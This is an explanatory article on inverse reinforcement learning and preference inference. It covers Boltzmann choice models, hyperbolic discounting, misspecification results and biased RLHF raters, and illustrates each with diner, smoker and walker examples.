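Even a complete record of a person's choices and the options they turned down can mislead if the person keeps making the same mistake. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that assumes people choose what they value could predict this person's behaviour very well but wrongly infer that they would rather smoke than quit.

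### Why slips average out and biases do not

The Boltzmann formula does allow for mistakes. For actions whose results are uncertain or come later, it becomes:

probability of an action ∝ exp(α × expected utility of the action)

Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. It includes the utility they expect from their later choices. As before, α sets how reliably they pick the better action. If one of two actions has an expected utility 1 unit higher than the other's, they pick it 73% of the time at α = 1, 88% at α = 2, and more than 99% at α = 5.

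As long as α is above zero, the better action is more likely to be chosen, so mistakes of this kind average out over many choices. At α = 2, a single choice is wrong 12% of the time, but the chance that at least five of nine choices are wrong is about 0.2%.

A systematic bias pushes choices in the same direction each time. Suppose the smoker values an evening without cigarettes 1 unit more than an evening with them, but a craving adds 2 units to the appeal of smoking. At α = 2, they smoke on 88% of evenings. Someone who had no cravings and simply valued smoking 1 unit more would smoke equally often.

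Suppose a learner initially assigns a 99% probability to the smoker valuing quitting, because the smoker has said so. Its choice model leaves out cravings, so it predicts that a person who values quitting will smoke on only 12% of evenings. It predicts that a person who values smoking will smoke on 88%. Each evening of smoking therefore multiplies the odds that this person values smoking by 0.88 ÷ 0.12, or about 7.3.

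| Evenings of smoking in a row | Probability that the person values smoking |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 7% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 5 | 99.5% |

An evening without cigarettes divides the odds that the person prefers smoking by 7.3, but such evenings are rare. After a month with 26 evenings of smoking and 4 without, the learner puts the odds at more than a quadrillion to one. More data improve its estimate of how often the person smokes, but it mistakenly treats that frequency as a measure of preference.

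Adding cravings to the choice model would prevent the false certainty, but it wouldn't settle whether the person wants to quit. "Values smoking" and "values quitting but has cravings" both predict smoking on 88% of evenings, so the evenings of smoking don't change the relative odds of the two. Other behaviour might help, since a person who keeps throwing away half-full packets probably wants to quit.

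Hunger could affect the risotto diner in the same way. If the risotto takes ten minutes and the steak takes forty, a diner who prefers steak but always arrives hungry may order the risotto every time, and each order will strengthen the assistant's inference that the diner dislikes meat.

### Hyperbolic discounting

Economists call the hungry diner's impatience discounting, which means giving less weight to a reward the longer one has to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting,

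present value = value ÷ (1 + k × delay)

where k sets how impatient the person is. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But if the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, they prefer the $110, which is worth $3.44 today compared with $3.23. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

Most inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting instead, which multiplies a reward by a fixed factor for each day of delay. With a factor of 0.9, $110 tomorrow is worth $99 now, so the person takes $100 today. Adding a month to both delays shrinks both values by the same proportion, so the preference doesn't change. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, point out that only exponential discounting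 never produces such reversals. They also cite extensive behavioural research suggesting that the hyperbolic form describes people better.

Evans and colleagues applied this to people looking for lunch on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Her route makes little sense whichever food she prefers. If she wanted the café, she should have kept walking, and if she wanted a doughnut, she should have gone to the other branch, which was closer to where she started.

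Discounting can explain it. As an illustration, suppose a doughnut is worth 5, a meal at the café is worth 10, k is 1 and delays are in minutes.

| Destination | Walk from the start | Present value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer doughnut shop | 4 minutes | 5 ÷ 5 = 1.00 |
| Doughnut shop on the way to the café | 5 minutes | 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83 |
| Café, by the shortest route | 7 minutes | 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 |
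| Café, by a detour | 8 minutes | 10 ÷ 9 = 1.11 |

The shortest route to the café has the highest value, so Alice takes it. Five minutes later she is at the door of the doughnut shop. A doughnut is now worth the full 5, while the café, still two minutes away, is worth only 10 ÷ 3, or 3.33.

Alice is a naive planner, which means she expects her future self to weigh the options as she does now. Beth has the same tastes but is a sophisticated planner. She foresees that she would give in at the door, so she rules out the shortest route and takes the detour, which has the next highest value. Without the detour, she would go straight to the nearer doughnut shop, unless she valued the café enough to trust herself to walk past.

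### From the walk to the walker

An observer sees only the route. To interpret it, Evans and colleagues' program starts with many possible walkers, who differ in how much they value each restaurant, what they believe about which ones are open, how steeply they discount, whether they are naive or sophisticated, and how reliably they choose. The program then uses Bayes' rule to find which walkers are most likely, given the route. Its prior assigns equal probability to all values within set ranges.

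The program uses joint inference, estimating preferences, beliefs and biases together, so it can also infer how they are related. Alice's route implies that either her choices are very random or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than a doughnut, or she wouldn't have set off towards it. But she can't value it so much more that she could resist the doughnut. With the numbers above, a café meal would have to be worth between 8 and 15.

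Beth's detour has another explanation if the noodle shop is closed. She may have been heading there, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the café. The surer she was that it was open, the better a strong liking for noodles explains her route. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence about her liking for noodles. An assistant needs to distinguish these explanations because Beth needs the shop's opening hours if she didn't know it was closed, and a way to avoid doughnuts if they tempted her.

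In one case, a walker eats doughnuts on two occasions out of three and takes Beth's detour to the café on the other. A model without time inconsistency infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as a mistake. The full model puts the probability that the walker prefers the café at 0.59. A walker who liked doughnuts best would have no reason to take a longer route to avoid them, and someone who struggles with temptation could easily give in twice.

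The 0.59 depends on the prior and rises if the prior gives less probability to very random choices. The model therefore also relies on an assumption about how careless people are.

### Human judgement as the standard

The walkers were fictional, so Evans and colleagues compared these answers with people's judgements rather than with real preferences. The 120 people in the first experiment knew that the walker was well informed, and they had seen evidence that the walker preferred the café. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. They gave lower ratings to wanting variety and wanting a long walk.

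In the second, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs for each route. Mistaken beliefs and plain preferences came ahead of temptation, so people don't assume a bias when a simpler explanation is enough. Temptation scores lower in the model because it explains the routes only if the values fall in a narrow range.

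In the third experiment, 27 of 50 people (54%) thought the walker who ate doughnuts twice preferred the café. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but the usual 95% margin for 50 yes-or-no answers is about 14, so the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 68%. The result therefore isn't good evidence that most people agree with the model, but it is good evidence that many people do more than count, because anyone who only counted would have answered doughnuts.

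A model can agree with human judges and still be wrong, because both may rely on the same mistaken theory of temptation. They may attribute a walker's choices to weakness of will when the walker just likes doughnuts on some days and the café on others. Evans and colleagues list finding an alternative to human judgement among their priorities for further work.

### Good predictions from the wrong values

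A model can accurately predict what people do next and still be wrong about what they value, so predictive accuracy is not a reliable test of inferred preferences. Suppose a boxer eats steamed vegetables for 29 evenings to make weight for a fight, then has a steak on the 30th. A model in which the boxer loves steamed vegetables predicts 29 of the 30 dinners. A second model includes the weigh-in but puts it two days early, so it predicts steak from the 28th evening on and gets only 28 dinners right. Choosing between the models by accuracy would favor the first, which is wrong about why the boxer ate the vegetables.

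If the fight were cancelled, the first model would keep recommending vegetables, while the second would immediately suggest steak. Plans that take a long time to pay off are especially easy to misread this way because most of the record covers the unpleasant part.

Testing the models in new situations would expose the mistake about the boxer but might not expose the one about the smoker, who may keep smoking in almost any situation. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar problem with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. A biased user can behave exactly as an unbiased user would in a rescaled version of the same environment, so passive observation cannot identify the bias. Researchers have also proved more generally that behaviour alone cannot separate what people value from the mistakes they make.

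### How accurate the choice model has to be

No choice model describes people perfectly, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested this on simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. The simulated people had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and an illusion of control over random events. When the learner treated them as Boltzmann choosers, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness was better than assuming none.

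In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) looked for a general relationship between the two errors. They measured the error in the choice model by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the model's probabilities match the person's and grows as they differ more. For example, if people who like meat order a meatless dish 30% of the time but the model's probability is 2%, the divergence is about 0.58.

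Hong and colleagues first show that, for any assumed model and any set of observed actions, they can construct a person whose choice probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's but whose true reward function is far from the inferred one. The construction requires actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal, and a person who deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions. They think this is unlikely in practice.

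Their second result sets a limit on the damage:

expected squared error in the reward function ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence

Halving the error in the choice model therefore halves the largest possible error in the reward function. The limit holds only if the choice probabilities are "strongly log-concave", and c measures how strongly. Roughly, this means making an option more rewarding can never turn people away from it. If someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better won't make them choose vanilla. The researchers found simple navigation problems where this condition fails.

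The limit can also be very loose. For a learner that is wrong about how much a person discounts the future, Hong and colleagues show that

divergence ≤ 2 × number of actions × largest reward × |g − h| ÷ ((1 − g) × (1 − h))

where g is the discount factor the learner assumes and h is the real one. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.99 and a real one of 0.9, the divergence could be as high as 360. The learner in the meat example was badly wrong with a divergence of 0.58, so a guarantee of no more than 360 is little comfort.

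The researchers' experiments are more encouraging than their formulas. In one, ten people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where they were trying to land. Players tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a choice model based on a near-perfect pilot and gradually blended in one trained on the players' flights. The inferred landing spot became more accurate as the share of the player-trained model increased. But every wrong model in this test was a blend of those two, so a designer who assumes the wrong bias altogether may not see such steady improvement.

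### Which mistakes the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far people's actual choices can differ from a learner's assumptions before it draws wrong conclusions, even with unlimited data. Any mismatch can mislead a learner that assumes perfect choices. One that assumes Boltzmann choices can have the wrong α and still rank all possible plans correctly. If it only needs to find the best plan, the person's exact choice probabilities don't matter, as long as the best action is their most likely one in every situation. This is a precise version of the claim that slips average out. The smoker doesn't meet the condition, because their most likely action is the one they wish they didn't take.

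Both kinds of learner fail if they assume the wrong discount factor or are wrong about what each action leads to. This result is limited because it counts two reward functions as either equivalent or different, so a tiny error is as much of a failure as a complete reversal.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 if the functions rank all plans in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For most pairs, it is close to 0.5. Skalse and Abate proved that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5.

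A restaurant version of their explanation shows why. A diner can go straight to the main course or have a starter first. Suppose a reward function is changed by adding 950 to the value of having the starter and subtracting 1,000 from the value of the main course that follows it. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 per course can't distinguish the new function from the old one, because 0.95 × 1,000 is 950 and the changes cancel. But for a diner whose real factor is 0.94, the changes add 950 − 940, or 10, to the value of having a starter, which could easily determine whether the diner has one. If the two factors were closer together, larger numbers would have the same effect.

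These numbers are unrealistic, since nobody gets 950 units of pleasure from soup and then loses 1,000 because a steak came after it. A learner whose prior rules out such values would be much safer, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results.

They also prove that an arbitrarily small error in the observed behaviour can almost completely reverse the inferred ranking, under the Boltzmann model and many others. Such a reversal is not always serious, because it can happen with people who hardly care either way. A diner who picks risotto 50.1% of the time and one who picks it 49.9% of the time have opposite preferences and nearly identical records, but giving either of them the wrong dish does little harm.

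Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring reward errors by squared distance. Doubling all of a person's values increases this distance without changing any ranking, while two people with weak but opposite preferences are close together by this measure. Skalse and Abate also call log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". These criticisms are fair, but the two sets of results are compatible, because Hong and colleagues describe average errors under favourable conditions and Skalse and Abate describe the worst case. Both suggest that discounting and false beliefs deserve more attention from designers than the exact value of α.

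More recent work extends these results to other imperfect learners and choosers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner with a slightly wrong model of how the world works, and separates the resulting error in the reward function from ordinary sampling error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still finding out what they like. If the learner knows only that this person's choices will be about as good as the best available in the long run, it can recover their favourite action in each situation but not how they rank the others. For example, a diner trying a new menu will eventually settle on a favourite dish, but their choices may not show which dish they like second best.

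### Biases that reveal preferences

People's biases can make their preferences easier to infer if the learner knows about those biases. Chan and colleagues compared how much a learner could infer from perfectly rational people and from biased ones, when its choice model was correct in both cases. In small random environments, the learner inferred preferences better from all but one of the biases they tried than from rational behaviour, at least at some strength of the bias. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses.

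Random slips are the simplest example. A diner who always orders their favourite shows which dish they prefer but not by how much. If the diner instead picks risotto over steak 73% of the time, and the learner is given that α is 1, it can infer that the diner values risotto 1 unit more than steak.

Short-sightedness can also make preferences easier to infer. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers merging into traffic, using four possible reward functions that differed in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four, so the learner did no better than guessing, which gives each function a 25% chance. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead merged normally if they cared little about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. With these drivers, the learner scored as well as if it had given the true reward function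 a 50% chance.

Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. They admit that the robot needs a precise model of the bias to benefit from it. Their learner also chose from short lists of possible reward functions, with only 64 in the random environments.

In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate drop that restriction and reach a less hopeful conclusion. In their example, a gym membership costs 1, a workout takes effort worth 16, and its benefits are worth 30 one step later. The person discounts hyperbolically with k = 1. Before they buy the membership, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it seems worthwhile. Once they have the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person buys the membership and never uses it, a sophisticated person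 doesn't buy it, and a resolute person buys it and exercises as planned.

Skalse and Abate prove that even with unlimited data, a learner that knows which type of person it is watching and exactly how that person discounts can still be unable to work out what would be best for someone with the same reward function who discounted exponentially. An assistant would need that answer to help the naive gym member act more consistently over time. A correct choice model is therefore not always enough without a prior that rules out some of the reward functions that fit the person's choices.

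### Biased raters in AI training

Training a language model on human feedback relies on the same choice model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the standard method treats a rater's choice between two answers as a binary logit, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) notes that this method also assumes raters choose rationally and in line with their long-term aims.

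Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested what happens when raters usually prefer biased answers. Each of their questions had a correct answer and an answer that a known bias would favour. In a famous example, people read about Linda, a former student activist, and most judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

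A small language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly before this training and less than 2% afterwards. When the researchers split the labels evenly, it answered 47.9% correctly. Raters who were wrong three quarters of the time produced a model that was wrong almost every time, because the training rewarded whichever answer scored higher, however narrow the lead.

To fix this, Horter and colleagues let α, which they call β, vary from one comparison to the next:

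β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s × (t − D)))

D is the probability that a bias influenced the rater's choice, as estimated by a second language model acting as a judge. The threshold t sets how high D must be before a choice loses much of its weight, and s sets how sharply the weight falls. The judge considers both the question and the rater's answer, so a rater who avoids the trap in a tricky question keeps their full weight. With this change, the model answered 67.6% of the questions correctly after training on the same biased labels.

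The method depends on a judge that can recognise the bias. It improved on ordinary training by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types where the judge was close to guessing. The judge also needed 20 labelled examples of each type, to correct it where it tended to pick the wrong answer as the biased one. Using the method therefore requires knowing which biases to look for and having some correct answers to start from.

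Unlike the Linda question, a choice of dinner usually has no correct answer. Horter and colleagues recognise that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend it because they do so only where long-running psychological research has found that people choose less rationally. A hungry diner is a harder case, because a judge might dismiss their risotto orders as impatience when the diner just prefers to eat sooner.

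## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from mistakes

Evans and colleagues' program could compare impatience with plain preference as explanations for a choice because its designers had specified which mistakes it should consider, including hyperbolic discounting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no learner, however powerful, can work out both what a person wants and how they go wrong from behaviour alone, even given a full account of everything the person would ever do.

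Their argument runs as follows:

1. A reward function and a planner together produce a person's behaviour. The planner turns the reward function into actions, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, including every bias.
2. An observer sees only the actions.
3. A planner and a reward function are a possible explanation if together they produce exactly those actions.
4. Every reward function belongs to at least one possible explanation, because some planner would turn it into those actions.
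5. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be.
6. Picking the sensible explanation therefore takes an assumption about what people want or how they reason, and the observer can't get this from the actions.

A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed actions would explain those actions whatever the person values, so every reward function fits the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

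### Three explanations of one risotto order

Suppose a menu offers only risotto and steak, the diner orders the risotto, and values run from −1 to 1.

| Who ordered | How they choose | Value of risotto | Value of steak | What they would rather have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect chooser | Takes what they value most | 1 | 0 | Risotto |
| A perfectly perverse chooser | Takes what they value least | −1 | 0 | Steak |
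| A rule-follower | Orders risotto, whatever it is worth to them | 0 | 0 | No preference |

The perfect chooser, the perverse chooser and the rule-follower can each account for a whole lifetime of the diner's behaviour. The perfect chooser's reward function gives 1 to whatever the diner does in each situation and 0 to everything else, so a diner who orders tripe after misreading the menu is treated as having wanted tripe. The perverse chooser's reward function reverses the sign of every value. The rule-follower has a very long rule that lists what to do in every situation.

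Nobody would believe any of these three explanations about a real person. A believable one might be that the diner likes both dishes, slightly prefers steak, and orders risotto when hungry or short of money. But it predicts the same orders as the other three.

Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advert. They may have wanted the product and chosen well, or the advert may have overridden their judgement without changing their tastes. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system could show people such adverts and naively conclude from the sales that they really like the product.

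### What unlimited data leave undecided

Armstrong and Mindermann assume a learner that knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Each explanation in the table is constructed to fit all of this behaviour, so observing it doesn't change the prior odds between them. Asking the diner doesn't solve the problem, because an answer is also behaviour, and the perverse chooser would still say that they love risotto.

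Ng and Russell described the problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If a person always chooses optimally, an observer can rule out most of these functions by watching the person in enough different environments. The problem is harder when the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, because this method no longer works.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one a scientist uses. The choice does matter for an assistant that has to bring the diner something, because the explanations in the table disagree about what it should bring.

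Suppose the assistant makes no assumptions about the diner's planner and knows only that each dish is worth between −1 and 1 to them. The worst mistake is to serve a dish worth −1 when the other was worth 1, a loss of 2. If the assistant tosses a coin, the worst expected loss is 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half of the maximum. This assistant therefore can't find a safer strategy than tossing a coin, however long it watches the diner.

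### Why the simplest explanation is not the sensible one

When many hypotheses fit the data, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest one. It is why we reject the theory that the sun has risen every day so far but will stop tomorrow. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something.

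Suppose we have the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function matching the diner's behaviour. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function gives a program for that behaviour. A few more instructions turn this program into any of the three explanations in the table. For the perfect chooser, they would be "value whatever the diner does at 1 and everything else at 0, then take the most valued action". Each of the three explanations is therefore at most c bits longer than the shortest one, where c is the length of the added instructions.

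Similarly, we can flip the sign of every value in the sensible explanation and have the planner treat each value as its opposite. The behaviour stays the same and the program grows by a few bits at most, so we can't reliably use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact reverse.

Both results hold for any programming language that can express the extra instructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much longer than the shortest one, and they give evidence for this but no proof. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as rational. Americans and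 Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and one person's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. If the conjecture is false, the sensible explanation would be about as simple as the absurd ones, so choosing the simplest explanation still wouldn't reliably identify it.

Explanations that are about equally simple can still differ greatly in probability. Under the standard simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a gap of 10 bits makes one explanation 1,024 times as probable as another. The proofs allow gaps of up to c bits, so a learner could strongly favour the sensible reward function over its opposite, or the reverse, depending on the programming language. Someone could even design a language in which the whole sensible explanation is the single character 0. But they would already have to know the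 sensible explanation to do this, so they would only be assuming it.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that penalising running time doesn't rule out the absurd explanations. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be similarly complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but it should still allow others that divide the complexity between the two.

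### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

Some of the missing assumptions are easy to supply. Hardly anyone always chooses what they want least, so an assistant can safely assume that people tend to choose what they want over what they don't. This rules out the worst errors, but the assistant still can't tell whether the hungry diner is being impatient or sensible.

Christiano made a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined a learner that has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do in any circumstances, and that only has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He considered even this problem wide open. Better prediction leads to better imitation of people, but a machine meant to do better than people needs a model of their mistakes to determine which parts of their behaviour to correct.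 Christiano thinks a crude model is good enough for driving somewhere, but probably not for designing a city.

Christiano argues that modelling people's mistakes is hard, but leaves open whether a good model exists. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their claims, but their proofs apply only to a learner that assumes nothing except that simpler explanations are more likely.

Even if people chose perfectly rationally, their choices alone wouldn't show what makes them happy. Kőszegi and Rabin (2007), in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, point out that a person's well-being may depend on the options they had as well as the one they took. In their extreme example, someone always chooses cake over a painful death but would be happiest if death were the only option. No choice this person makes could refute this possibility, so we rule it out by common sense. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that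 economists have always relied on such assumptions.

Mild assumptions may be enough to reveal preferences and mistakes together. Suppose people prefer more money to less, whichever way a coin lands. After seeing three heads in a row, someone chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The second bet is better if the coin is fair, and they would have chosen it if they hadn't seen any flips. They evidently believe that tails is due, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy.

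The same person, again after three heads, chooses a bet that gives four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that gives five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. They give up a piece of fruit to get the oranges on tails, which they wrongly think is more likely. An observer who knows about this mistake can infer that they like oranges more than apples, but one who assumes they understand coins would find the choice baffling.

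This method works well for mistakes about facts, because there is a right answer to compare the person's bets with. It is harder to apply when the possible mistake is about what the person wants. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Köszegi and Rabin, 2008) gives the example of a pregnant woman who plans and expects to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. If she had underestimated the pain, the anaesthetic is better for her. If she had judged the pain correctly but couldn't resist relief, the best policy would have been to hold her to her plan. She made a mistake under either theory, but the two theories imply opposite policies. Köszegi and Rabin suggest looking for situations in which the theories predict different behaviour. That may work for these two, but it can't separate theories that predict the same behaviour in every situation.

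One way to identify mistakes is to let people judge their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted their decisions to follow, then had them choose between lotteries. When their choices broke a rule they had endorsed, many people revised the choices to fit it. For those people, their own judgement is a fairly uncontroversial standard, though Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 experiment in which some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

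*A Simple Experienced Choice Model (2026)* identifies preferences using another assumption, that a person's errors disappear once they have experienced the options. This seems reasonable for a diner who has eaten both dishes many times, but less so for the smoker, who already has plenty of experience with cigarettes.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision, but interpreting that process takes assumptions too. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning pair. Both explanations fit her call, although their reward functions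 are exact opposites in this situation. If an observer could see that she calculated her chances from the cards and calls when she expects to win, they could conclude that she wants the money. But they would first have to make assumptions about which process in her brain represents "expects to win".

### Learning biases from tasks with known goals

If an observer knows what someone is trying to do, the ways they fall short show how they plan. The observer can then use this to interpret their behaviour in tasks where their goal is unknown. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this idea on simulated people moving around small mazes in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty.

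Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of person. One planned perfectly, five had a bias such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. For each kind, they trained a neural network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards to learn how the person planned, then used it to infer the rewards in 1,000 others. They also tried a version without any known rewards, which started from the assumption that the person planned almost perfectly and adjusted from there. They measured success by how much of the possible reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards.

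| How the program modelled the person | Average share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Learned from mazes with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from a perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Assumed Boltzmann choice | 79.7% |
| Assumed perfect choice | 67.0% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | −3.9% |

The last row comes close to demonstrating Armstrong and Mindermann's argument in practice. This program predicted a perfect planner's moves in new mazes about as well as the program that had learned from known rewards (63% accuracy compared with 62%), but the values it inferred were worse than useless.

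Learning the biases gained about 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann choice. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact planning method. With a perfect simulated person, the exact method reached 98.1% and the network reached 86.9%. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases.

The network does better in the full results than that suggests. The exact method did better for all six noise-free simulated people, including the biased ones, but it did badly for some of the noisy ones, scoring under 9% for two of them. It averaged 71.9% over all 12, compared with 89.5% for the network. Real people are noisy, so the network might work better for them, although tests on simulated people in mazes can't show whether it would.

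The method also depends on two assumptions that it can't get from the data: that somebody knows what the person wanted in the first set of tasks, and that the person plans in the same way in the second set. The researchers admit that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. An assistant that knows a diner was trying to catch a train might learn how badly they judge walking times, but this wouldn't show that they also misjudge how long they can wait for a steak.

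Assuming that people plan imperfectly but not absurdly also lets a program infer what a person was trying to do when their plan failed. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues do this by modelling a person as someone who plans a little way ahead, acts, and then plans again.

### Decisions made under uncertainty

Some decisions reveal much more about a person's preferences than others. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies yes-or-no decisions by someone who can't be sure of the right answer, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. It builds on inverse decision theory, which infers from such decisions how bad the person considers each kind of error.

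Suppose a vegetarian diner often can't tell whether a kitchen makes its risotto with chicken stock. They order the risotto when the chance of stock is below 25% and refuse it when the chance is higher. At 25%, the two risks must balance:

0.25 × harm of eating stock = 0.75 × harm of missing a suitable risotto

So eating stock is three times as bad for this diner as missing out. If every menu listed the stock, the diner would avoid it, and an observer couldn't tell from their orders how much they mind it. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no number of decisions made without uncertainty can reveal this trade-off.

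With uncertainty, they can calculate how many decisions are enough:

number of decisions ≥ ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (p × ε)

Here ε is the acceptable error in the estimated threshold, δ is the acceptable chance of missing by more than that, and p measures the frequency of decisions close to the threshold. If all levels of risk are equally common, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find the diner's threshold to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If decisions close to the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

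The method also works for some people who decide badly. For example, a busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which information the doctor ignores, the formula is nearly the same. If not, the observer needs to see many more decisions, and the possible ways of deciding have to satisfy a further technical condition. But if the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, and not how they fall short, even unlimited data don't determine the trade-off exactly.

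None of this contradicts Armstrong and Mindermann, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that a right decision is better for the person than a wrong one. That excludes the perverse chooser, who would secretly hope for stock but have the same 25% threshold. They also assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the person minimises expected harm. These assumptions are much weaker than perfect rationality, and they let the observer infer an exact trade-off, so this is probably the most useful of the replies where it applies. It doesn't apply to a choice between two familiar dishes, because neither order is a right answer that the diner might miss.

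### Inferring values from other values

We can also infer some of a person's values from others, because values support one another. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx (2025) writes that he can be confident Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never met the cousin or seen how they react to scorpions. He infers this from other things the cousin surely values, such as health.

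De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines do the same. He calculates an outcome's value to a person as the value they place on it for its own sake, plus the value they expect it to add by changing the chances of other things they care about. For example, suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccination that she thinks will cut her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. If having flu is worth −100 to her and staying well is worth 0, the vaccination is worth −5 − (−20), or 15. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that Miriam enjoys being vaccinated. A system that represents her reasons would infer that she wants to avoid flu, and could predict that she will wash her hands. Similarly, an assistant that knew a diner avoided meat out of concern for animals could predict that they would probably refuse foie gras, even if it had never seen them do so.

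This would help a great deal with outcomes that a person has never faced, which was de Font-Reaulx's aim. It does less to separate preferences from mistakes. He assumes that people pursue their goals sensibly, and he accepts that many sets of values can fit the same behaviour. The formula also works equally well with the signs reversed. If Miriam valued flu at 100, the vaccination would come out at −15, and if she perversely chose whatever she valued negatively, she would get vaccinated for that reason. Her values would still be consistent with one another. The structure of someone's values can therefore extend an inference from one outcome to another even when the inference is mistaken.

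### When there may be no settled preference

All of these replies assume that the person has a preference and that the difficulty is in finding it. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) discusses two kinds of choice for which this assumption may be false.

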